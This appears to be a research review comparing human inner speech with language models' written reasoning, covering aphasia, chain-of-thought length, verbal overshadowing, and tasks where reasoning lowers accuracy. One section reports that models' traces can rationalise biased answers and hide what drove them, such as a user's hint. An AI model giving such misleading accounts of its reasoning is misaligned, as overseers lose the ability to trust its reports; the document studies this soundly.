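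The second part of the argument is that languages have features that suit communication. Common words tend to be short, which saves speakers effort, and word order tends to keep related words close together. Many words also have several meanings, which Fedorenko and colleagues take as a sign that language developed for communication. They argue that ambiguity lets speakers reuse short words, because listeners can usually work out the meaning from context, whereas a language for private thought would have no reason to be ambiguous. The linguist Noam Chomsky has treated ambiguity as a sign that language didn't develop for communication.

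Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, reply that a brain area can show little activity during a task that language has shaped. Someone who learned to count with number words may later compare quantities without using those words. People who never learned number words have trouble with exact quantities, even if they live in a society that uses numbers. In laboratory experiments, people learn categories more easily when the defining features are easy to name.

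Lupyan et al. also interpret the evidence from aphasia differently from Fedorenko and colleagues. They cite studies in which people with aphasia did worse at non-verbal reasoning and at noticing that cherries and bricks have the same colour. Blocking language in healthy people causes some of the same problems. Fedorenko and colleagues expect some people with aphasia to have such problems, because damage to the language areas often extends to neighbouring regions. They think a few people who reason normally with almost no language are enough to show that reasoning doesn't require it.

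The two sides are partly answering different questions. The aphasia cases are strong evidence that an adult can reason without using language at that moment. They can't show whether that person would have learned to reason equally well without language, or whether language makes some tasks easier. Fedorenko and colleagues describe the evidence on those questions as complex and controversial. They also note that a useful symbol need not be a word, since a person can write "9" instead of "nine".

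Watumull gives a more radical reply in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*. He argues that language, like art, isn't "for" anything, but that it creates thoughts, primarily for communicating with oneself. His argument is philosophical and linguistic, so it doesn't account for the people with aphasia who can still do mathematics.

The experiments on blocking inner speech don't settle the dispute either. Repeating "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" occupies the brain areas that plan speech movements, which Fedorenko and colleagues distinguish from the areas that handle meaning and grammar. A person who can't say a sentence silently might therefore still have access to what the words mean.

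### The trace as working memory

Lupyan et al. compare a model's written reasoning to inner speech, because using either before answering can improve performance. Written reasoning most closely resembles silent rehearsal, which keeps information available for the next step. A person has to keep repeating a phone number to remember it, but a model can attend to a number hundreds of words after writing it.

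Writing also lets a model carry out longer sequences of calculation. Each token takes one pass through the model's layers, and the chosen token then goes back in at the first layer. If a model has L layers and writes n tokens before answering, the longest possible chain of steps is:

longest chain = L × (n + 1)

A model with 32 layers can do at most 32 calculation steps in a row if it answers immediately, but up to 3,232 if it writes 100 tokens first. However, a result from the last layer can return to the first layer only through the token the model chooses. If the model works out a subtotal of 48, writing "48" makes that number available for further calculation. Text that someone else fixed in advance can't pass on a new result this way, although it gives the model more positions at which to calculate in parallel.

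This fits a finding in Hu, Gu and colleagues' survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) that reasoning models make effective use of about as many layers as the models they were built from. Their improvement therefore seems to come from writing longer text, not from processing each token more deeply.

Writing out its reasoning can help a model choose between gambles. Suppose one gamble offers a 10% chance of $100 and another a 50% chance of $30. The first is worth $10 on average and the second $15, so a model has to do two multiplications and compare the results. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which models chose almost perfectly when they wrote out their reasoning. When they didn't, they chose erratically and sometimes ignored the probabilities.

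In Lei and colleagues' experiment, making models start with "The answer is" cut their accuracy on open-ended maths questions by more than half, so the models also needed written work for many of those questions. Newer models may need to write less for a given problem, since they can work out more before producing the first word.

The reasoning models that people normally use carry results from one step to the next mainly in words. Some researchers have built systems that can do this without words, by feeding the model's internal numbers back into it.

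### Is it the words or the length?

If a model's written reasoning helps because of what the words mean, writing more words shouldn't by itself improve the model's answers. Wang and Reid (2026) tested this in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* by having 25 models answer the same questions many times. They then looked for pairs of reasoning traces in which a model followed the same plan but one trace was at least 1.5 times as long as the other.

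Matching the plans matters because models tend to write more when they are struggling. Among all the traces from one Qwen3 model, longer ones were less likely to be correct, with a correlation of −0.25. This relationship almost disappeared once Wang and Reid compared traces that followed the same plan. On a test of competition mathematics, the longer trace changed accuracy by the following number of percentage points, depending on which model judged whether the plans matched:

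| Models | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.9 | +3.2 |
| Other reasoning models | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Models not trained to reason | +0.4 | −2.4 |

The benefit for the DeepSeek models is small, and other models with the same starting point and training recipe didn't show it. On a set of easier arithmetic problems, some models without reasoning training gained from longer answers, by 7.9 points in one case.

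When a longer trace succeeded and the shorter one paired with it failed, the extra text was more likely to contain a check, such as putting the answer back into the equation. Restating or elaborating a step made no difference. These results suggest that most reasoning models can manage with something like condensed inner speech, as long as they keep the useful steps. They don't show that a model could do without the trace, because even the shorter traces contained a complete plan.

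Wang and Reid also tried supplying the reasoning themselves. They took a model's trace, had a model write short and long versions of it, and hid the numbers so the answer couldn't just be copied. According to the judge they used for every task, the long version led to better answers in 20 of 32 combinations of model and task, and the gain was typically 1 to 4 points.

The effect of the long version varied greatly by task. It raised one model's accuracy by nearly 28 points on a task that involved joining letters together, but lowered another model's by about 21 points on a task about coin flips. The extra words can therefore distract a model as well as help it.

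The long version's advantage on arithmetic problems roughly tripled in a further test that used a different placeholder for the numbers. A short step such as "12 + 8 = 20" becomes almost meaningless without its numbers, while a longer version still explains that someone had some apples and bought more. But the main experiment also hid the numbers, and the further test used fewer problems and different settings, so it isn't clear what caused the increase.

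The best evidence that length alone doesn't explain why written reasoning helps comes from padding. Wang and Reid lengthened a short piece of reasoning with fluent text unrelated to the problem, which changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points across six models. Real reasoning of a similar length beat the padded version in every model, by 2 to 25 points. Other researchers have trained models to benefit from meaningless tokens on some tasks, so extra processing can help, but it doesn't seem to explain most of the benefit of ordinary written reasoning.

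### Does the trace show what led to the answer?

A model can depend on its trace even if the trace is a misleading account of its reasons. Suppose a user asks which of two investments is safer and hints that they prefer the second. The model might write an argument about fees and conclude that the second is safer, without mentioning the hint. If deleting the argument changed the answer, that would show that the model used it. But the hint could still have determined which argument the model wrote.

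Wang and Reid cite a study by Turpin and colleagues, which found that models' written reasoning can systematically rationalise biased answers. Hu and colleagues count such mismatches between the written reasoning and the internal computation among the known failures of reasoning models. The previous section described an extreme case, in which models were given an answer first and then wrote reasoning towards it.

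To find out whether a model uses its trace, researchers can cut the trace short, insert a mistake or paraphrase it. If the answer stays the same when the second half is missing, the model probably didn't need that half. If an inserted mistake leads to a wrong answer, the model relied on that step. If a paraphrase makes no difference, the meaning mattered more than the exact wording.

These tests have their own problems. Wang and Reid cite a 2026 study by Garcia finding that the results can depend on where the answer appears in the text. For example, a model's answer may match a corrupted trace because the model copied the last number in the text, not because it followed the faulty argument. Edited text also differs from what the model would have written. In a pilot study, Wang and Reid compared 335 of their long rewrites with what a model would normally produce, and the model would have rejected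 the first token of every rewrite.

Psychologists can stop people from using inner speech, but they can't change one sentence of it and see whether the person reaches a different conclusion, as researchers can with a model's written reasoning. Psychologists also have to rely on people to report what they said to themselves.

According to Hu and colleagues' survey, the sentences in a trace that most influence the answer tend to be those that set out a plan or deal with uncertainty. When a model rechecks its work, it mostly confirms the answer it already has. This is compatible with Wang and Reid's finding about checks, because a check that rarely changes the answer could still account for a gain of one or two points.

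### What should a restriction on words cost?

If the words in a trace carry results from one step to the next, a restriction should do the most harm when it removes a result that the model needs and can't express in another way. A rough estimate of the loss in accuracy is:

loss ≈ (accuracy with a trace − accuracy without one) × share of useful content lost + cost of an unfamiliar style

In Lei and colleagues' experiment, the difference in the brackets was 51 points. A restriction that removed a tenth of the useful content might therefore lower the score by about 5 points. If the model could get around the restriction with a synonym, the score would barely change, apart from the effect of style. This estimate is crude because some steps matter more than others, and losing a single subtotal can make a whole calculation wrong.

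The padding experiment supports the first part of the formula, since irrelevant words were a poor replacement for reasoning. Most reasoning models also did equally well with shorter traces when the plan stayed the same, which supports it too. The human results are broadly similar. Blocking inner speech impairs people most when they have to keep words in mind, and has little effect when they are completing visual patterns.

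Other results suggest that the style of a model's reasoning can affect its accuracy even if no content is lost. Forcing a model to reason in a particular language can make it less accurate, even though the same steps can be expressed in that language. GPT-OSS-20B also became less accurate after Kwon and colleagues trained it to follow instructions about capitals, commas and other features of its traces. Using capitals or omitting commas shouldn't remove a step from a calculation, but some of the training examples had shortened reasoning, and training on a few hundred examples can itself reduce accuracy.

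A model might make more mistakes in an unfamiliar style because it has seen less text in that style. Ku and colleagues describe tests in which GPT-4, an older model, decoded a simple cipher. It was right 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely series of words, although the decoding rule was equally easy to apply. The tests measured only answers, but the same weakness could affect each line of a reasoning trace written entirely in capitals.

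Models may also find substitutes, as the people who tapped their fingers did. When Lei and colleagues switched off the reasoning mode, many models worked through the problem in the answer instead. Restricting only the trace could therefore seem harmless because the model had moved its reasoning elsewhere.

Arithmetic would be a good way to separate these effects. A ban on digits changes the style of a trace, but a model can still write "forty-eight". A ban on both digits and number words removes the obvious ways to record a subtotal. If the model relies on the written words to calculate, accuracy should fall much further under the second ban, mainly on problems that need a subtotal. If the unfamiliar style is the main problem, most of the loss should appear under the digit ban alone.

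## When does putting thoughts into words make performance worse?

People do worse on some tasks after putting their thoughts into words, and the same could be true of models. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) gave models six such tasks and found that written reasoning clearly lowered performance on three. Keeping words out of a reasoning trace should still lower accuracy if the model needs them to carry results from one step to the next.

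### Describing a face

The best-known of these tasks comes from a 1990 experiment by Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler. People watched a video of a bank robbery and then spent 20 minutes on an unrelated task. Half then spent five minutes writing a description of the robber's face, while the others did something else. Everyone then tried to pick out the robber from photographs of eight men who fit a similar description. Liu and colleagues report that 64% of the people who hadn't described the robber chose correctly, compared with 38% of those who had.

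This effect, called verbal overshadowing, surprised psychologists because rehearsing something usually helps people remember it. Later experiments tended to find smaller effects. A 2001 meta-analysis put the average at about 12 percentage points, which may still be too high because small studies seem to have been published more often when their results were significant.

To get a better estimate, Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered replication report*, repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories with the original video and photographs. Each laboratory registered its plans before collecting data. However, the shared instructions mistakenly had people describe the robber straight after the video and then do a crossword for 20 minutes, when the crossword should have come first. After one laboratory noticed the error, 22 of the laboratories ran the experiment again in the intended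 order.

| Order of tasks | Laboratories | Effect of describing the robber on correct choices (95% interval) | Original effect with a similar order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video, description, crossword, line-up | 31 | −4.0 points (−7.2 to −0.9) | −22 points |
| Video, crossword, description, line-up | 22 | −16.3 points (−20.5 to −12.1) | −25 points |

When the description came just before the line-up, all 22 laboratories found that it made people worse at identifying the robber. When the crossword separated the two, no single laboratory found a clear effect, and a small average effect appeared only when the data were combined. The original estimate of −22 points was very imprecise, with an interval from −44 to just below zero, so the true effect may never have been that large.

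Changing the order of the tasks changed both the delay before the description and the delay after it, so the replication can't show which delay the harm depends on. If the harm depends on seeing the line-up immediately after giving a description, it matters little to the police, who rarely hold a line-up that soon. If it depends on describing a face some time after seeing it, it could affect most witnesses.

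### Why a description might do harm

One explanation is that a description is a poor record of a face. According to *Eyewitness Memory for Person Identification*, people describe a face by its distinctive features but recognise it as a whole. A witness who has written "short brown hair, thin lips" may start looking for a man who fits that description, which will match several men in the line-up.

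Describing a face may instead change how people look at the next one. After listing features for five minutes, they may examine the photographs feature by feature rather than take in each face at a glance, as they normally would. This shift should wear off, which would explain why the effect was so much smaller after a 20-minute crossword. The shift should also make people worse at recognising faces they never described.

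A third possibility is that describing the robber makes people more cautious about choosing anyone. In both versions of the replication, among people who answered wrongly, those who had described him were more likely to say that he wasn't there and less likely to pick an innocent man. *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy* describes the opposite as typical, with wrong picks making up most of the extra errors. A line-up without the robber would help distinguish caution from worse memory. If describing him makes witnesses more cautious, they should pick fewer innocent men from it than witnesses who gave no description, but if it makes their memory worse, they should pick at least as many.

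Words can help perception as well as interfere with it. *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship* points out that describing a face sometimes helps people recognise it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an experiment in which saying an object's name aloud helped people find it faster, but slowed them down when the object matched the name poorly. The effect of words seems to depend partly on how well they fit what a person is looking for.

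### Saying thoughts and explaining them

In 1993, Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks extended the idea to problem-solving. They reported that talking made people worse at insight problems, in which the answer seems to come all at once, but not at logical problems. Other researchers have disputed this. In a 2010 experiment by Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty, thinking aloud hurt performance more on spatial problems than on verbal ones, whether or not the problems required insight.

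This dispute matters for research methods because psychologists often study reasoning by asking people to think aloud. Ericsson and Simon argue in *Verbal Reports as Data* that talking changes people's thinking only if they have to say things they would not otherwise have attended to. A person who mutters "eight times three" while multiplying is only voicing a thought they already had. But if they have to explain why they chose to multiply, they must come up with a reason, and that may change what they do next.

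A 2011 meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best covered 94 studies that compared people who talked during a task with people who worked silently. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on accuracy (a correlation of −0.03), even on visual tasks. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did somewhat better on average than those who worked silently. Both kinds of talking tended to slow people down. Ericsson was testing his own theory, but a later experiment by other researchers gave a broadly similar result for thinking aloud.

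In *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025), Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues asked 640 people to think aloud while combining four numbers to make 24, and had 60 people solve the same kind of problem without being asked to talk. The think-aloud group solved 49% of the problems and the other group 53%, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The think-aloud group also took about seven seconds longer per problem. Both groups found the same problems difficult, which suggests that talking didn't change how they reasoned. But the comparison group was small, and the researchers discarded about a fifth of the think-aloud attempts because people had said nothing relevant.

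A model's reasoning trace is closer to an explanation than to thinking aloud. A prompt such as "Let's think step by step" makes the model write steps it would otherwise leave out and then rely on them. Judging by the human evidence, this could help or hurt performance, depending on the task.

### Three tasks on which models also did worse

Liu and colleagues compared models' direct answers with their answers after written reasoning. They expected reasoning in words to hurt models' performance, as it can hurt people's, when the harm comes from language itself, either because words record something poorly or because putting things into words encourages people to look for simple rules. They chose three tasks of this kind and three in which the harm seemed to come from something more specific to people.

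The first task used artificial grammars, which work like maps of one-way streets. Each street is labelled with a letter, and any route from start to finish spells a valid string. A model received 15 valid strings and had to classify a new string as valid or invalid. Half of the new strings were valid, and the others had one letter changed. People can often do this task without being able to explain how, and they do worse if they first try to put the pattern into words.

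Across 4,400 questions from 100 grammars, most models also did worse when they reasoned in writing. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Direct answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, scored 57.7% on a smaller set of these questions, while GPT-4o scored 94.0% by answering directly. Liu and colleagues compared two different models because they couldn't switch off o1-preview's reasoning. But GPT-4o scored about 63% on the same questions when it reasoned in writing, so most of the 36-point gap appears with GPT-4o alone.

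In one trace, GPT-4o wrote that every example had seven letters, although one of them, "FDXDC", has five. It then rejected "DGBDQC", a valid string, for having six. A model that answers directly doesn't have to state a rule, so it has no false rule to follow.

In the face-matching task, a model was shown one face and had to pick the image of the same person from a set of five. Liu and colleagues generated the images so that all the faces in a question fitted the same description, including eye colour and hair type. Written reasoning lowered the scores of all six models. GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2%, Claude 3 Opus from 44.0% to 29.6%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 66.0% to 54.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by only 3 points, from 97.8%. The other two models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, both with and without written reasoning, so their results mean little.

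This resembles verbal overshadowing, but the first face stayed in the model's context throughout, so the model didn't have to remember it. In a further test of 100 questions, the five people had different descriptions, so words should have been enough to tell most of them apart. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell from 61% to 32%, a larger drop than before, which also fits poorly with the idea that the description was too vague.

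### How a tidy rule gets stuck at 80%

The remaining task on which reasoning in words made models perform worse was learning labels that mostly follow a rule. Liu and colleagues showed a model ten vehicles, one at a time, and asked whether each belonged to Class A or Class B. After each answer, they told the model the correct class. They repeated the list up to 15 times, in a different order each time, stopping early if the model got all ten right in one pass. Earlier vehicles and their correct classes stayed in the model's context.

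Half of a list might look like this:

| Number plate | Description | Correct class | Class predicted by the rule "cold climates are A, warm climates are B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A23BCD | Drives on glaciers | A | A |
| B34EFG | Made in Norway | A | A |
| D56KLM | Drives in jungles | A | B |
| G89TUV | Made in Africa | B | B |
| K23CDE | Used on safaris | B | B |

The climate rule is right for four of these five vehicles, and for eight of ten on a full list with two exceptions. But it will get the same two vehicles wrong however many times the model goes through the list.

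A model could also look up each vehicle's answer by its number plate. This is useless on the first pass, when every plate is new. From the second pass onwards, the model has seen "D56KLM" with the correct answer, A, and can repeat it. A model that does this for every vehicle will get all ten right on its second pass.

GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes when it answered directly, which suggests that it was using the plates. With written reasoning, it needed 12.5 and often failed to finish within the limit of 15. After 15 passes, it still got only about eight vehicles right. Written reasoning also raised the average for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2.3 passes to 6.4, and for Claude 3 Opus from 2.4 to 5.5.

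Occasionally checking a plate isn't enough. Suppose the model gets every ordinary vehicle right and looks up each of the two exceptions with probability *m*, using the climate rule the rest of the time. Its chance of finishing on any pass after the first is:

p(all ten correct) = m²

If *m* is 0.9, the model has an 81% chance of finishing on each pass. If *m* is 0.2, the chance is 4%, and the model will probably still be making mistakes after 15 passes.

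People who have to explain their answers on a task like this also learn more slowly, apparently because explaining leads them to look for a general rule. Such a rule is often useful, and GPT-4o did better with written reasoning on the first pass, when it had no answers to look up. But it kept using the rule later, even after feedback had shown where the rule was wrong.

### Three tasks on which the human result did not carry over

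On the other three tasks, written reasoning had mixed effects or made little difference:

| Task | Why thinking in words may harm people | What is different for a model | Effect of written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether two statements can both be true | They talk themselves into accepting a contradiction | It has read a lot of formal logic | Large gains in some models, small losses in others |
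| Judging how full a glass must be to pour at a given angle | Imagining the movement works better | It has no experience of tilting a glass | No significant change |
| Choosing the best of four apartments | They can't keep all the details in mind | The details stay in its context | Mostly gains |

In the logic task, a contradictory pair might be "If Ana is in Paris, she is in France" and "Ana is in Paris but not in France." People without training in logic become worse at spotting such contradictions after explaining how both statements could be true. On one set of these questions, written reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53% to 94%, but its direct answers were close to chance, so it had little room to get worse. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro started higher and lost 4 to 8 points with written reasoning on the two sets taken from existing language tests. Familiarity with logic therefore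 can't be the whole explanation.

On the glasses task, models scored between 35% and 42% when they answered directly, compared with 25% for guessing. People do well on this task by imagining the glass tilting. If models have no equivalent ability, written reasoning can't interfere with it. But the experiment used only 100 questions, and one model's 8-point fall in accuracy was not statistically significant, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

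The apartment task is based on a 2004 experiment in which people saw 48 facts about four apartments, each for a few seconds. Those who then thought carefully made worse choices than those who did a distracting task. A model can look back at the facts instead of having to remember them. On the hardest version, written reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 50% to 62%. Llama 3.1 70B's score fell from 42% to 6%, but mainly because it often failed to give an answer. A large 2015 replication by Nieuwenstein and colleagues found no advantage for distracted people, so there may have been no real human effect for models to reproduce.

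### Does the human evidence help to find such tasks?

Written reasoning lowers accuracy on some tasks in any large collection, so Liu and colleagues checked whether they had found such tasks more often than random selection would. They took 378 comparisons between direct answers and written reasoning from a review of standard tests. They drew 50 of these at random, the same number as in their own experiments, and repeated the draw 100,000 times.

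None of the random samples had as large an average drop in accuracy as the paper's results, and only 11 had at least as many individual drops. This is good evidence that psychology was a better guide than chance, even with the three unsuccessful tasks included.

But random choice is easy to beat, because standard tests include a lot of mathematics, where written reasoning helps most. Anyone who avoided mathematics would have had an advantage. The 50 comparisons also come from only six tasks, and the logic task alone accounts for 15. Results from the same task tend to resemble each other, so the test probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

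Liu and colleagues' more useful prediction was that putting thoughts into words would harm models' performance only if models share the limitation that causes the harm in people. The results on all six tasks fit this reasonably well. They acknowledge that they had to adapt the tasks for models, which may have removed the harm in some cases.

### Where written reasoning still lowers accuracy

The models in these experiments date from 2024. Newer models reason much better, but written reasoning can still lower their accuracy, most clearly on questions about images.

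The closest recent counterpart to verbal overshadowing is in Zhang's *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026). Zhang asked models questions such as which of two overlapping shapes was in front. On 2,850 questions, written reasoning significantly lowered accuracy in six of eight open models, by 1.4 to 9.2 points, and raised it in one. Part of the drop came from drawings in which the front shape was always larger, an easy clue for a direct answer. Without those drawings, three models lost accuracy and one gained.

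The content of the models' reasoning caused the harm. When Zhang replaced the reasoning with equally long, irrelevant text in a separate turn, accuracy stayed within 2.3 points of the direct answers. Showing the image again after the reasoning recovered less than a point, so the models hadn't simply lost track of it.

Zhang then kept each model's written reasoning, removed its concluding sentence, and replaced the image with one for which the opposite answer was correct. In one test, Zhang mirrored a photograph so that a cup on the left appeared on the right. Scores ranged from 0, if the answer never changed with the image, to 100, if it always did. Seven open models averaged 69.6 when they answered directly, but only 3.4 when their earlier reasoning was in the context.

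A model's written reasoning may mislead it, much as a poor verbal record may mislead witnesses. Zhang examined 3,014 cases in which a model answered correctly when asked directly but incorrectly after reasoning. In 57% of them, the last relation the model stated between shapes before its conclusion was false. In another 24%, that relation was true but the model drew the wrong conclusion from it. In the models Zhang probed, the internal representations usually still contained the correct order of the shapes while the model was writing the opposite.

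There was also something like the shift in processing proposed for people. Models often assume that whatever is lower in a picture is closer, and in all 13 open models tested, they relied on this shortcut less after writing. That helped some models when the shortcut was misleading, but others also lost useful clues. Zhang's overall account of when written reasoning helps is approximately:

change in accuracy ≈ accuracy of the written relation − accuracy of the direct answer − loss from wrong conclusions

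If a model's direct answers are right 80% of the time, the relations it writes down from the image are right 75% of the time, and wrong conclusions lower its accuracy by another 3 points, written reasoning should reduce its accuracy by about 8 points overall. A model whose descriptions of the image are as accurate as its perception should lose very little.

The leading closed models did not lose accuracy, and they described the images as accurately as they answered questions about them. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon also followed the image when it contradicted what they had written. Three other closed models, which Zhang tested with reasoning mode off, followed their own text, as the open models did. Relying on written text is therefore avoidable for language models, though still common.

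Written reasoning can also help a model answer one question about an object but make it worse at answering another. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), two open models looked at objects built from coloured blocks. With up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, their accuracy at counting the different colours rose from 49% to 59%. Their accuracy at counting the blocks, some of which were hard to see, fell from 37% to 20% with up to 4,096 tokens. It is easy to list colours in words but much harder to describe how two views of an object fit together. In 42 of 44 hand-checked traces that ended in a wrong answer, the model had misread the image at some point. The prompts for reasoning also told the models how to break down the problem, so the changes in accuracy may not be due to the reasoning alone.

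Poor images can make the problem worse. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) found that blurring medical images lowered accuracy more when models reasoned in writing than when they answered directly. But direct answers also lost fairly little accuracy when the researchers removed the image altogether, so the models may partly have been guessing from the wording of the question.

### Reasoning that never reaches an answer

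Some of the apparent harm comes from reasoning that never finishes. According to *You Only Think Once* (2026), when small models fail on mathematical questions with diagrams, it is often because they keep rechecking an unclear label or angle until they run out of space. When they did reach a conclusion, they were more accurate than when they answered directly, although the questions they finished may have been easier.

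Unfinished reasoning may also affect results on questions about what other people believe. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on stories with questions such as "Where does Ana think Ben thinks the ball is?" On the hardest set, OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest reasoning setting and 69.3% at its highest. Qwen3-8B scored 55.8% without its reasoning mode, 48.1% with it, and 70.6% when the researchers stopped its reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer.

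Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning is harmful on such questions, but they generally limited models' output to 2,048 tokens. DeepSeek-R1's errors were concentrated in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly the length at which that limit would cut off English text, so many of them could be the result of reasoning that was cut off. Repeating the test with a much higher limit would show how often models reach a wrong conclusion because they reasoned for too long. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) studies that problem directly by examining what happens when a model keeps reasoning after first reaching the correct answer.

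The evidence on ordinary text questions is weaker. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) used 100 questions that are easy for people but tend to mislead models, such as whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an office across the street. Reasoning raised the overall scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 3 points each, but it lowered GPT-5.4's score by 27 points on questions about everyday physics and Claude's by 20 points on questions that depend on the exact scope of a phrase. Each category had only five questions, so one or two could account for each drop.

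*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) had more data for each task. With four worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B correctly judged whether a string was a palindrome 95.2% of the time without reasoning and 88.6% of the time with it. Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way. The rule for palindromes is easy to put into words, so the explanation for faces or artificial grammars doesn't fit Qwen's drop in accuracy. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that reasoning helps on tasks that need step-by-step computation but can lower performance when a model mainly has to recognise a pattern.

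### Telling a model to reason less, or differently

If written reasoning harms performance because a model describes something badly and then relies on the description, telling it to answer directly should help. GPT-4o would have gained 23 points on the artificial grammars and about 13 on the faces by answering directly. Lei and colleagues found that the same instruction can hurt performance on calculations, and models often keep reasoning despite it.

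Telling a model to reason differently can work very well if the better method is easy to state. In the vehicle task, Liu and colleagues tried adding several instructions for GPT-4o:

| Added instruction | Runs in which GPT-4o learned the whole list with written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Focus on the number plate and ignore the other features | 11 of 30 |
| Check whether an earlier vehicle had the same plate | 14 of 15 |
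| Both | 15 of 15 |

With both instructions, it finished on the second pass every time, as it did when answering directly. Telling it what to focus on helped much less than telling it what to do. But whoever wrote the instruction already had to know that the plates held the answer.

A similar hint helped much less on the artificial grammars. Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to look at which pairs of letters appeared next to each other, a sensible method given how the strings were made. Its accuracy rose from 64% to 68%, far below the 87.5% it achieved by answering directly. Having the model generate several lines of thought and vote on the best one improved accuracy by only about 2 points over ordinary written reasoning.

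A model answering a question about an image can be told to look again before it answers. Zhang tried several changes that required no training, and on average none did better than a direct answer on new questions. Training worked better in a small trial with one open model. Zhang changed the image while keeping the written reasoning fixed, and rewarded the model for the answer that matched the image. On natural photographs, the model learned to check the image again after writing its reasoning.

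Limiting the length of the reasoning is a compromise that keeps a model from running out of space before it answers. But Gong and colleagues found that the best limit varied between tasks, even for the same model. Qwen3-32B did best with 2,000 tokens on the stories about nested beliefs and 1,000 on a set of conversations.

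## Where does the analogy fail, and which tests would show it?

Liu and colleagues' point about shared limitations also applies to suppression, because a person and a model may both mention a forbidden sheep, but for different reasons. Ku and colleagues describe three levels for comparing minds with models: the problem they solve, the steps they use to solve it, and the neurons or circuits that carry out those steps. When a ban fails in both people and models, their behaviour matches, but they may not be using the same steps.

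The human explanations of failed suppression have six main parts, and some have a closer counterpart in a model than others:

| Part of the human explanation | Nearest thing in a model | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor that checks for the thought | Traces of the forbidden word inside the model, or checks written during reasoning | The traces exist, but that checking causes them is an inference |
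| An effortful search for other thoughts | Scoring every possible next word | Established, but it happens with or without a ban |
| Limited attention | Interference between two tasks | Some evidence, none of it involving a forbidden word |
| The end of suppression | Cancelling or deleting the instruction | Small models sometimes keep following cancelled instructions |
| Resistance to being told | Nothing known | No evidence of a motive to resist |
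| Self-report | Statements about its own reasoning or behaviour | Sometimes accurate, but unreliable |

### The monitor and the search

According to ironic process theory, checking for a suppressed thought helps bring it back. Ramnauth and Scassellati, like Peng and colleagues, suggest that models do something similar, keeping the forbidden content active so they can compare their writing with it. Neither group has shown that models do any checking.

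To find out whether a model uses the information it carries about a forbidden word, researchers have to change that information and see what happens. Rana did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by running the same question with and without a ban, then copying activations from the run without the ban into the run with it. This raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38 where the ban had worked, and lowered it by up to 0.15 where the ban had failed.

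The ban therefore acts through the numbers Rana replaced, which came from the last few layers. In some failures, the ban makes the word more likely. A monitor that backfires could cause this increase, but so could simply reading the word.

Two of Rana's other results fit poorly with a monitor that checks for the forbidden word. The model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of the failures, but also in 93% of the successes. The strongest push towards the word came from the feed-forward networks, the parts of each layer that process each position separately. They pushed towards it whether or not the prompt contained a ban, so they were probably contributing the obvious answer, such as "Paris", rather than checking for a forbidden word.

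The other half of Wegner's theory is the effortful search for something else to think about. A model doesn't need a separate search to find another word, because it scores its whole vocabulary at every step. If software blocks one word completely, the other probabilities rise in proportion:

p(other word after blocking) = p(other word) / (1 − p(target))

Suppose "sheep" has a probability of 0.5, "cows" 0.3 and "pigs" 0.2. Blocking "sheep" raises "cows" to 0.6 and "pigs" to 0.4. Finding a good way to avoid a word can take more work, especially if the whole sentence was leading up to it, but a model can do that work in its reasoning trace.

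Candussio and colleagues also tested an actual monitor. In one version of their Taboo experiment, a program checked each finished word and, if it was forbidden, made the model go back and choose again. Gemma 3 4B followed the rules in 96.4% of its descriptions, slightly more than when the researchers only told it the forbidden words. When Gemma also acted as the guesser, the answer was among its ten most likely words for 17.0% of the monitored descriptions, compared with 11.3% of those written with only the instruction. Checking for a word therefore doesn't have to make it more likely. In Wegner's theory, checking for a thought makes it more likely because the same mind both checks for the thought and produces it.

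### Resistance and self-report

People told not to eat candy felt that they had lost some freedom, but nobody has shown anything comparable in a model. If models resisted orders, harsher bans should backfire more, but threatening punishment made almost no difference to trajectory anchoring in Peng and colleagues' experiment. Models are also trained on many stories about people who defy orders, and could imitate them without any motive of their own. A better test would vary how forceful the ban is while naming the target equally often.

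Wegner's students rang a bell when they thought of the bear. A model can write that it keeps thinking about aquariums, but it may only be writing what a person would write. Lindsey counts such a statement as introspection only if it meets four conditions. The statement must be accurate, and it must change if the internal state changes. The model must not have inferred it from its own earlier text. The model must also have registered the state internally before describing it, so a tendency to say "aquariums" that comes out as "I am thinking about aquariums" would not count. Lindsey could test this last condition only indirectly.

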